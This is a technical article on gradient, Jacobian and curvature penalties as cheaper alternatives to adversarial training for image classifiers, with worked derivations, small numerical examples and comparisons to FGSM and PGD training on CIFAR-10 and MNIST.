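# Input-gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties as substitutes for adversarial training

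## Adversarial training and the idea of penalising sensitivity instead

Input-gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties are extra terms in the training loss of a neural network classifier. They make the loss, or the class scores, less sensitive to small changes in the input. Researchers study them mainly as a less compute-intensive substitute for adversarial training, the standard way of making an image classifier resistant to deliberately altered inputs.

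Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. The classifier mislabels it, even though it differs only slightly from an input that the classifier labels correctly. In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern to a photograph that was too faint for a person to see, changing no pixel value by more than 0.007. GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

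Adversarial training requires a precise definition of a "slightly" altered image. Let x be the list of pixel values in the original image, and let δ be the list of changes made to them. The perturbation budget ε is the largest allowed size of δ, as measured by a chosen norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Budgets in different norms can't be compared by their numbers alone. For example, an image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, so changing each by the full 8/255 gives δ an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

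### The worst case as a training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss ℓ small. For classifiers the loss is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst loss within the budget in its place:

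min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The quantity in brackets is the adversarial loss. If it is low enough at some input, no attack within the budget succeeds there. A low adversarial loss is therefore a much better target than resistance to one particular attack, but nobody can compute the loss exactly for a large network. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, point out that finding the true maximum is NP-hard.

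Adversarial training uses a good δ, not necessarily the best one. At every training step, an attack searches for a damaging δ, and the optimiser then updates the weights on x + δ as if it were an ordinary training image. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the attack finds the exact maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds for the usual networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, so they justify the update empirically. They restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the local maxima it reached were far apart but had very similar loss values. This makes it plausible that one decent search comes close to the maximum, though gradient methods could still miss a rare point with much higher loss.

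The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest such search. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every pixel value. The attack throws away the sizes of these derivatives, keeps their signs, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

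If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the worst δ in the ℓ∞ budget. For real networks it is only a guess, though often a good one. In tests by Mądry and colleagues on the MNIST handwritten digits, FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut the accuracy of a normally trained network from 99.2% to 6.4%.

Such small changes do so much damage because they all push the output in the same direction. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign attack shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n while the ℓ∞ size of δ stays the same. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) later corrected the growth rate to √n at the start of training, because initial weights shrink as the number of inputs grows.

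Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. It starts at x or at a random point within the budget, takes the gradient at the point it has reached, moves by a small step α along the signs, and then projects back:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xᵗ)) )

For the ℓ∞ norm, the projection Π clips any pixel value more than ε from its original back to that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8, so without clipping a pixel could move 14 levels. The network they trained this way classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named.

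*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, the gradient-based FAB attack, and the Square Attack, which only queries the network's outputs. On more than 50 published models, in all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

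### What the attack steps cost

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass, about as much work as an ordinary weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that training with k steps takes roughly k + 1 times the computation of normal training, with k passes for the attack and one for the weights. In its timings on CIFAR-100, normal training took 811 minutes, training with two PGD steps took 2,053 and training with seven took 5,157, or about 620 minutes for each extra step. More hardware helps only so far, because each step needs the perturbation produced by the previous one, as *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) observes.

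The simplest way to reduce the computation is to set k = 1, but for years this seemed not to work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that the failure was mostly due to where the step starts. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD. Starting each training attack from the clean image gave 0% robust accuracy, while starting from a random point within the perturbation budget gave 44% after about 12 minutes of training. Seven-step PGD training with the same engineering speed-ups reached 51% in 69 minutes. However, if the step is too large, single-step training with a random start also collapses to 0% robust accuracy, a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting.

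Since 2020, sensitivity penalties have had to compete with adversarial training that uses fast attacks as well as slow ones. The computation required for adversarial training remains a problem. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, describes PGD training as the de facto standard, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists the multi-step attack as a major limitation.

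### Three derivatives, on an image of two pixels

The attack steps estimate how far the loss can rise near x. Derivatives at x provide some of the same information without any search, and a very small classifier is enough to show how much.

Take an image with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, and a network that computes one score for each of two classes:

s_A = 3x₁ − 5x₂ + b
s_B = −x₁ + 3x₂

A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose the image is (0.5, 0.5), the correct class is A, and the constant b is set to about 3.10 so that the network gives A a probability of 3/4. The loss is then −ln 0.75, or 0.288.

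The Jacobian J is the table of derivatives of each score with respect to each pixel value. Here its rows are (3, −5) and (−1, 3). It does not depend on which class is correct.

The input gradient ∇ℓ is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Here it equals (−1, 2), so raising x₁ lowers the loss, raising x₂ increases it, and the loss is twice as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁. The gradient follows from the Jacobian by the chain rule, ∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities (3/4, 1/4) and y is the correct answer (1, 0).

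The input Hessian H holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the gradient changes as the pixels change. Its rows here are (3, −6) and (−6, 12). Its eigenvalues measure the curvature along particular directions. The curvature is 15 along (−1, 2), the direction of the gradient, and 0 along (2, 1), where the loss does not change.

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the gradient has 3,072 entries, the Jacobian 30,720 and the Hessian more than nine million, so no practical method computes the full Hessian.

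### Which penalty acts on which term

The Taylor expansion puts the gradient and the Hessian into one forecast of the loss at the altered image:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Suppose the attacker of the two-pixel image has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, which is not especially large. FGSM picks δ = (−0.1, 0.1). The first-order term adds 0.3 to the loss, giving an estimate of 0.588. The second-order term adds another 0.135, raising the estimate to 0.723, close to the true loss of 0.745. With two classes, the network misclassifies the image once the loss exceeds ln 2, or 0.693. The gradient alone therefore predicts a correct answer, while including curvature correctly predicts the error.

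For an attacker with budget ε in the ℓp norm, the largest value of the first-order term is ε‖∇ℓ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and ℓq is called the dual norm of ℓp. Against an ℓ∞ attacker the dual norm is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute derivatives, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε. With ε = 0.1 and absolute derivatives of 1 and 2, the increase is 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3. An ℓ2 attacker does best by moving along the gradient, and because the ℓ2 norm is its own dual, the increase is 0.1 × √5, about 0.22. The norm used in a gradient penalty therefore determines which kind of attacker the penalty corresponds to.

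| Penalty on | What training makes small | Part of the expansion | Two-pixel value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | ‖∇ℓ‖ in the dual norm | ∇ℓ·δ | 3 (ℓ1 norm) |
| Jacobian | the entries of J, usually their squared sum | ∇ℓ·δ, through ∇ℓ = Jᵀ(p − y) | 44 |
| Curvature | H, along one or more directions | ½ δᵀHδ | 15 (largest eigenvalue) |
| Linearisation error | the gap between ℓ(x + δ) and ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ·δ | everything after the first-order term | 0.157 |

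The rows overlap somewhat. In the two-pixel network the scores are linear, so all the curvature comes from the softmax and the loss, and shrinking J also shrinks H. Only the linearisation error uses a point away from x. The other three describe the network at x or immediately around it, and a network can have a small gradient at x but a steep loss a short distance away. This can cause gradient masking, where gradients are a poor guide for an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

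### An older idea, put to a new use

The first of these penalties is more than twenty years older than adversarial training. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, wanted better accuracy on unseen characters, and reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output. They added a term built from the Jacobian to the training loss and called the method double backpropagation. *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992) reported gains on further networks and test sets. This work did not consider adversarial attacks. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, used a Jacobian penalty to defend against adversarial examples, but found that the full version required too much computation and penalised each layer separately. A year later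 Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, started from the min-max problem, replaced the loss with its first-order expansion, and derived the dual-norm penalty σ‖∇ℓ‖_q, where σ is the perturbation size limit. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) then offered an efficient algorithm for differentiating such a penalty with respect to the weights. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced input-gradient regularisation as "a very old idea" and tested double backpropagation as a defence in its own right.

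## When a gradient penalty matches single-step adversarial training

Lyu and colleagues derived their dual-norm penalty by assuming that the loss is linear in the pixel values near an image. If this is nearly true, adding the penalty has the same effect as training on single-step adversarial examples. Otherwise, the two methods have different effects, and the penalty is usually too weak.

### From the worst step to a penalty

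Write g for the input gradient ∇ℓ(x). The first-order increase in the loss has a ceiling of ε times the dual norm because of Hölder's inequality:

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖g‖_q

The attacker reaches the ceiling by changing pixel value i by

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

For q = 1 this is the FGSM step, and for q = 2 it is a step of length ε along the gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the result for every ℓp norm.

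Random noise does far less harm because its product with g is zero on average. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this difference on MNIST digits at ε = 0.25. A network trained with random changes of ±ε to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, while a similar network trained on FGSM examples misclassified only 17.9%.

Their training loss was an equal mix of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM copy. Putting the first-order result into this mix gives

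½ℓ(x) + ½ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_q

so the mix is equivalent to a gradient penalty of weight ε/2. The factor of one half comes only from the clean images. Training on adversarial examples alone, as Mądry and colleagues did, would correspond to a weight of ε. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, derived the same equivalence with weight ε and gave the size of the error: it shrinks as ε² when the loss is smooth. They call the penalty total variation regularisation, after a technique from image processing that also penalises the average size of a gradient.

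The two objectives have nearly equal values and, to first order, also give the same weight updates. Adversarial training holds δ fixed while it updates the weights, whereas the exact gradient of the penalty also accounts for how the best δ changes with the weights. But because δ already maximizes g·δ, a small change in δ leaves the product unchanged to first order, so the two updates agree. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried a version of FGSM training that differentiates through δ. It took longer and made no significant difference.

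The gradient penalty and single-step adversarial training agree when steps are small. With larger steps, single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, and the penalty does not necessarily fail at the same step size. According to *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a gradient-norm penalty works without the random start that FGSM training needs.

### A classifier for which the worst case is known

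Logistic regression makes it possible to check the approximation exactly. The model computes one score w·x + b and predicts the class from its sign. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the margin be m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can lower the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁, and FGSM finds the step that does this. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the worst-case loss is therefore

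ln(1 + e^(−m + ε‖w‖₁))

The gradient penalty uses only the slope at the clean image. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient is (1 − P)‖w‖₁, where P is the probability the model assigns to the correct class.

Suppose the margin is 2 and ‖w‖₁ is 10. Then P is 0.881, the clean loss is 0.127, and the gradient norm is 1.19.

| Budget ε | Margin after the attack | True worst-case loss | First-order estimate | Share of the true increase |
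| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.246 | 64% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.485 | 30% |

At the largest budget, the attack flips the prediction, but the estimated loss of 0.485 is below 0.693, the two-class threshold for an error. Finlay and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest successful attack by dividing the gap between the image's loss and that threshold by the gradient norm. For this image, the formula gives (0.693 − 0.127) / 1.19, or about 0.47, while the true value is 0.2.

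The estimate is too low because the loss is convex in the margin. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, and the first-order estimate follows the tangent at the clean image. The loss rises by 0.12 per unit of margin lost at a margin of 2, and by 0.73 per unit at a margin of −1. The attack moves the image towards the steeper part of the curve, but the penalty uses the slope at the clean image for the whole step.

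Raising the penalty's weight doesn't correct this underestimate, because its size depends on the image. With ε = 0.3, the true increase is 1.6 times the estimate for an image with margin 0, 3.3 times for margin 2 and 6.2 times for margin 6. The penalty underestimates the increase by the largest factor for the images the model classifies most confidently, because the loss is flattest there.

Deep networks are harder to reason about because their loss need not be convex in the pixels. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the class scores are linear in the pixels, the cross-entropy is convex, and the first-order estimate is too low for the same reason as above. Once the attack switches a unit, the estimate can be too high or too low. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank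 Householder Expansions* notes the same limit for its own linear expansion, which describes only the linear region around the input, while PGD can follow the loss into neighbouring regions.

The logistic model also shows how an input-gradient penalty differs from ℓ1 weight decay, an older penalty on the weights themselves. Weight decay of strength ε adds ε‖w‖₁ to the loss whatever the image. At ε = 0.1 this gives 1.127 for the image above, far more than the true worst-case loss of 0.313. Weight decay always overestimates the worst case, because the loss never rises by more than one unit per unit of margin lost. The true worst case therefore lies between the gradient penalty and weight decay. Goodfellow and colleagues found weight decay too strong on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well there with ε = 0.25, but with a weight decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer, the network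 got stuck at more than 5% error on its training set.

### Why the norm is often squared

Many gradient penalties use ‖g‖² instead of ‖g‖. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the square from a different kind of attacker. A hard budget fixes one scale, so training may ignore an attack that needs a perturbation only slightly larger than ε. They instead let the attacker use a perturbation v of any size, at a cost that grows with the square of its length:

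max over v of [ ℓ(x + v) − ‖v‖² / (2τ) ]

A larger τ makes big perturbations cheaper. To bound the maximum, let C be the highest curvature that the loss has anywhere, in any direction of unit length. Taylor's theorem then gives

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ‖g‖_* ‖v‖ + ½C‖v‖²

where ‖g‖_* is the dual norm. With r for the length of v, the attacker's gain is at most

‖g‖_* r − ½(1/τ − C) r²

If τ is less than 1/C, this is a downward parabola in r. Its peak is at r = τ‖g‖_* / (1 − τC), and its height there is

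(λ/2)‖g‖_*², with λ = τ / (1 − τC)

This is the penalty in the paper's Proposition 3.1. The text just before the proposition gives the curvature term as C‖v‖², without the ½. The same steps would then lead to λ = τ / (1 − 2τC), so the published formula for λ is correct only with the ½ in place. (The paper has another slip nearby: for a hard budget it multiplies the gradient norm by the inverse of the budget, when it should multiply by the budget itself.)

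The logistic model can again be used to check the bound. Its highest curvature in the ℓ∞ norm, C, is ‖w‖₁²/4, or 25. With τ = 0.02, λ is 0.04 and the penalised loss is 0.155. Solving the attacker's problem numerically gives 0.145, so the bound holds and is not very loose. Leaving out the curvature and setting λ = τ gives 0.141, which is too low to be an upper bound. With the extra factor of two, 1 − 2τC would be zero and there would be no finite bound.

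The quadratic cost therefore turns an underestimate into an upper bound, provided that λ is large enough for the curvature. In practice, nobody knows C for a deep network. Finlay and Oberman say that τ and C need not be known because λ absorbs them both, and they tried λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. But this makes λ hard to interpret. Solving the formula for τ gives τ = λ / (1 + λC), so for a fixed λ, the bound covers a weaker attacker as the curvature rises, and the curvature keeps changing during training. The proposition also requires the loss to be twice continuously differentiable, which it is not for a ReLU network.

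Squaring the gradient norm also changes which images the penalty affects most. The pressure to reduce ‖g‖² is proportional to ‖g‖, so images with steep loss dominate, while ε‖g‖ gives every image equal weight. The squared penalty corresponds to an attacker with a quadratic cost, who takes longer steps where the loss is steeper, and the unsquared penalty corresponds to an attacker with a hard budget, who always uses all of it.

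### The CIFAR-10 comparison of 2019

Lyu and colleagues used the link between penalties and adversarial examples but didn't compare training with each in an experiment. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10, training many copies of a small network with six 64-channel convolutional layers and a final linear layer. Some copies had an ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty on the input gradient. Others trained on an equal mix of clean images and single-step ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, or on images from seven-step PGD. They varied the regularisation strength for each method and measured clean accuracy and vulnerability, meaning how often an attack within the test budget changed the predicted class.

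Training with the penalty gave almost the same results as training with the single-step attack of the matching norm, at every strength. The curves of accuracy against vulnerability nearly coincided for all these methods, including seven-step PGD. A network's average gradient norm also predicted its vulnerability, almost regardless of how the network had been trained. Replacing PGD as the test with single-step attacks or DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary, changed the scale of the vulnerability but hardly changed the shape of the curves.

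To the researchers' surprise, the ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties were interchangeable once their strengths were rescaled, although theory matches each norm to a different attacker. They attribute this to the gradient's coordinates behaving roughly like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms are then proportional, so reducing one also reduces the other.

These results are good evidence for the first-order approximation, but only at the tested budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 levels out of 255. The usual budget of 8/255 is more than six times as large, which multiplies the first-order term by about six and the second-order term by nearly forty. The agreement with seven-step PGD is also less impressive than it looks, because extra attack steps add little when the loss is almost linear over the whole budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues were testing the Taylor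 expansion and state that they did not intend to recommend one defence over another.

Their own data show signs that a gradient penalty falls short even at small budgets. In a later experiment with CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, they compared the gradient at each clean image with the average slope of the loss on the way to its adversarial copy. The clean-image gradient was only about half as large, so a penalty there would have accounted for about half of the increase in loss. They suggest that this may be why PGD training works better in practice than single-step training.

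Finlay and Oberman tested this directly at both scales. They trained larger CIFAR-10 networks, one with a squared ℓ1 penalty (λ = 1) and others with seven-step PGD. They then ran four attacks on 1,000 test images and counted the most successful attack on each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared ℓ1 penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% |
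| PGD-7 at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% |
| PGD-7 at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% |

At 2/255 the penalty comes within two points of the best PGD network, a gap that chance could explain with 1,000 images. At 8/255 it is almost 13 points behind. Part of that gap arises because the PGD network that did best at 8/255 gave up much more clean accuracy. But the PGD network trained at 2/255 beats the penalty in every column, so the loss of clean accuracy can't explain all of it. The 2019 result for small budgets did not carry over to large ones with these networks. Later work on natural input gradients came much closer to adversarial training on ImageNet, with 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 against 56.1% for the best adversarial training.

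### Why gradients grow with the size of the image

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute large gradient norms, which may account for most of a network's vulnerability, to the number of pixel values, d. Their √d growth rate for a linear model comes from the initial weights, which are typically about 1/√d in size to keep a neuron's output steady regardless of how many inputs it has. Making robustness independent of image size would require weights of about 1/d, which are so small that the signal would die out in a deep network.

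In a multilayer network, the derivative of a class score with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and zero otherwise. A layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the number of paths by n. It also multiplies the expected square of each contribution by 2/n, the variance of the weight, and by ½, the chance that the ReLU is on. These factors cancel, so the network's depth and layout don't affect the result, and only the factor of 1/d from the d-dimensional input remains.

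The proof needs several assumptions:

- The network consists of layers, and a ReLU follows every neuron.
- Each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights.
- The weights have mean zero and variance 2/n, with independence between layers and no correlation between weights that leave the same neuron.
- Every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output.

Standard initialisation meets the conditions on the weights, and convolutional networks meet the last one except near the edges of the image. The proof does not cover residual networks, which have shortcuts around their layers. The growth rate is the same for ℓ2 attacks if the budget keeps the typical change per pixel constant, because the budget then grows as √d while the ℓ2 norm of the gradient stays constant. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so by this estimate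 a newly initialised network is 7 times as vulnerable on it.

The assumptions stop holding once training begins, so the researchers ran experiments. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information and makes the task no harder. After training, the ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d on test images, though not on training images. Vulnerability grew in the same proportion, while clean accuracy hardly depended on image size. PGD training reduced the growth, and enough of it stopped the growth, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. The same growth appeared on a 12-class set of real photographs, where PGD training gave better results at full resolution than on shrunken copies. This suggests that large images are not a handicap in themselves.

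The theorem concerns the slope of the loss at a point. It doesn't prove that a small step changes the predicted class, which depends on how far the linear approximation holds. Three later papers address this for networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that, when each layer is much narrower than the one before, following the gradient for a distance of roughly ‖x‖/√d flips the sign of the output for most inputs. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step of about that length is enough in networks with a single hidden layer, even a very wide one. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) shows that such examples also exist in networks of any constant depth, because these networks are very close to linear around a typical input. All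 three results support the √d rate, but only for untrained weights.

### Exact dynamics for linear regression

The results so far compare two objectives, or the networks at the end of training. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, follows the whole course of training for some simple models, including linear regression. There the worst case has an exact formula. If the model's error on an example is e = w·x − y, an ℓ2 attacker can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖, and the worst squared-error loss is

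½(|e| + ε‖w‖)² = ½e² + ε|e|‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖²

The input gradient of ½e² is e·w, so the middle term is exactly the dual-norm gradient penalty with weight ε. The last term, which is missing from the first-order argument, has the form of a ridge penalty and penalizes large weights directly.

Sabelli compares this objective with ridge regression, not with an input-gradient penalty. The ridge objective is the ordinary squared error plus (λ/2)‖w‖², except that λ and the learning rate change during training. The middle term makes this possible. Shrinking |e|‖w‖ means reducing both the error and the weights, so on average the term acts partly like a higher learning rate and partly like extra ridge regularisation. For Gaussian inputs the matching strength is

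λ = (ε² + ε√(2/π) / Q) / (1 + ε√(2/π) Q)

where Q is the length of w divided by the root-mean-square error. With ε = 0.5, λ is 0.87 when Q is 0.5, and 0.11 when Q is 5. Regularisation is strong while the model fits badly and fades as the fit improves, much as the gradient penalty on the logistic model fades for confident predictions. No ridge penalty of constant strength would follow the same path.

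The two procedures agree closely, but in a narrow setting. The inputs come from a single Gaussian class with mean zero, each training step uses a new example, and the input dimension tends to infinity in proportion to the number of steps. The systematic part of the updates is then identical, and only the random part differs. Over a fixed training time, the gap between the two average squared errors, and between the two squared weight lengths, is at most Cε²(1/2 − 1/π), or about 0.18Cε², provided the errors and weights stay bounded and away from zero. The constant C may depend on the training time but not on the input dimension, so the gap need not vanish in high dimensions, though it is small when ε is small.

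If Q settles, the weights converge to the ridge solution for the final λ. With noise-free labels, uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and a very small learning rate, the final λ is zero for every ε up to √(2/π), about 0.80, so adversarial training ends at the ordinary solution. When ε is at least √(π/2), about 1.25, adversarial training shrinks all the weights to zero. These thresholds depend on a linear model's worst perturbation lying along the same line for every input, which is not the case for deep networks.

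## Computing an input-gradient penalty: double backpropagation and finite differences

A gradient penalty measures how the loss changes with the pixels, so training with one requires differentiating that gradient again, this time with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation computes this second derivative exactly. In 2019 Finlay and Oberman replaced it with a difference between two ordinary losses, which is faster on large networks and also penalises some curvature.

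### Double backpropagation, pass by pass

For one image, the procedure has four stages:

1. A forward pass computes the loss ℓ(x) and stores the activations of every layer.
2. A backward pass runs from the loss all the way down to the pixels and gives the input gradient g.
3. The chosen norm turns g into a single number, for example R = ‖g‖₂².
4. A second round of backpropagation differentiates R with respect to the weights, and the optimiser adds λ times the result to the usual weight gradient.

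*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the first two stages as a single network of twice the depth, with g near its end. The last stage backpropagates through this longer network, retracing first the backward pass and then the forward pass. To retrace the backward pass, it sweeps from the pixels up to the output, starting with the derivative of R with respect to g and multiplying by each layer's weights, with every ReLU left on or off as it was for x. For the unsquared ℓ1 norm, the starting vector is sign(g), the FGSM direction, so the sweep computes how fast each layer's activations would change as x moves in that direction.

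The forward pass matters too, because the weights affect g in two ways. The logistic model from the previous section is small enough to show both. Its input gradient is −(1 − P)yw, where P is the probability of the correct class, so the squared ℓ2 penalty and its weight gradient are

R = (1 − P)²‖w‖²
∇R = 2(1 − P)² (w − P‖w‖² yx)

The term w comes from the backward pass, which multiplies by the weights, and the term with yx comes from the forward pass, where the weights also determine P. A step against ∇R therefore shrinks the weights and raises the margin on this image.

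To compare running time, Etmann counts how often each method applies a layer's weights, excluding the computation of weight gradients. With L layers, ordinary training takes 2L − 1 operations and double backpropagation takes 4L − 1, about twice as many. The 4L − 1 count assumes that the program computes g once and uses it for both the loss and the penalty. A penalty on another derivative, such as that of a single class score, can't share this work and generally takes 5L − 2 operations.

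Measured times are close to these counts. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that each batch took slightly more than twice as long as in ordinary training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* counts five passes for training with the penalty, two for ordinary training and eight for three-step PGD training. On a vision transformer, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 0.75 seconds with ordinary training and 2.94 seconds with PGD. Etmann's formula would also give five passes for a program that shares no computation. Single-step adversarial training needs only about four passes, so the penalty saves time only compared with multi-step adversarial training.

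Double backpropagation also roughly doubles the storage needed per image. Ordinary backpropagation can discard the values of the backward pass as soon as it has used them, but double backpropagation has to keep them along with the activations, because stage 4 differentiates through them. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) gives memory use and floating-point overflow as reasons to avoid the method. It instead carries derivatives forward along with the activations and penalises the squared Jacobian accumulated up to each layer. In its experiments, the largest input gradients of a plain ReLU network were nearly three times those of a network with this penalty. The drawback is that a full Jacobian has one column for every input value, or 3,072 columns at every layer for a CIFAR-10 image.

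*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* computes its regulariser from the weights, without input gradients. The method takes as much computation per epoch as 2.8 PGD steps, and on MNIST it takes 8.7 times less than 40-step adversarial training. It matches 40-step training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 norm and three-step training up to 2%, but does worse than each beyond those limits.

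### A finite difference in place of the second derivative

Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks. Their alternative takes a short step of length h along the gradient and measures how much the loss rises:

‖g‖₂² ≈ ( (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h )², with d = g/‖g‖₂

The program computes g as before, scales it to length one to get d, and then treats d as a constant. It computes the loss at x + hd and runs ordinary backpropagation on the squared quotient. This requires only first derivatives, because the program doesn't differentiate d with respect to the weights. Ignoring d's dependence on the weights is harmless to first order, for the same reason that adversarial training can hold δ fixed.

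The weight gradient of this penalty is easy to write down. With Δ for the difference ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x), it is

(2Δ/h²) · ( ∇ℓ(x + hd) − ∇ℓ(x) )

where ∇ here means the derivative with respect to the weights. The point x + hd is a single-step adversarial example with a very small budget, and the penalty extrapolates from it. Suppose that h is 0.01, the gradient norm is 0.5 and the penalty's weight is ½. If the loss is nearly linear, Δ is about 0.005, and the total update is 50 times the weight gradient at x + hd minus 49 times the one at x. Adversarial training, by contrast, simply takes the weight gradient at a point much further away.

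In Finlay and Oberman's tests, the finite difference was roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and roughly 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Both methods need about the same number of passes, so the speedup probably comes from avoiding second derivatives. Their doubts about whether double backpropagation would scale now look too strong, since *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used it to train an ImageNet transformer on eight data-centre GPUs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) describes gradient regularisation in its finite-difference form when comparing it with adversarial training and other methods that encourage smoothness.

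### What the approximation error does

The quotient is not exactly equal to the gradient norm. By Taylor's theorem,

(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h ≈ ‖g‖₂ + ½h · dᵀHd

where dᵀHd is the curvature of the loss along the gradient. The penalty therefore rises when the loss bends upwards, even if its slope at x stays the same. Finlay and Oberman present this as an advantage, since the method discourages curvature without ever computing it. In a ReLU network, most of the bending happens where units switch on or off. Double backpropagation describes only the linear region around x, whereas a finite difference can register a steeper region next to it.

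In the two-pixel network from the first section, the squared gradient norm is 5 and the curvature along the gradient is 15. The finite-difference penalty is 5.35 with h = 0.01 and 9.52 with h = 0.1, so nonlinearity accounts for nearly half of the penalty at the longer step.

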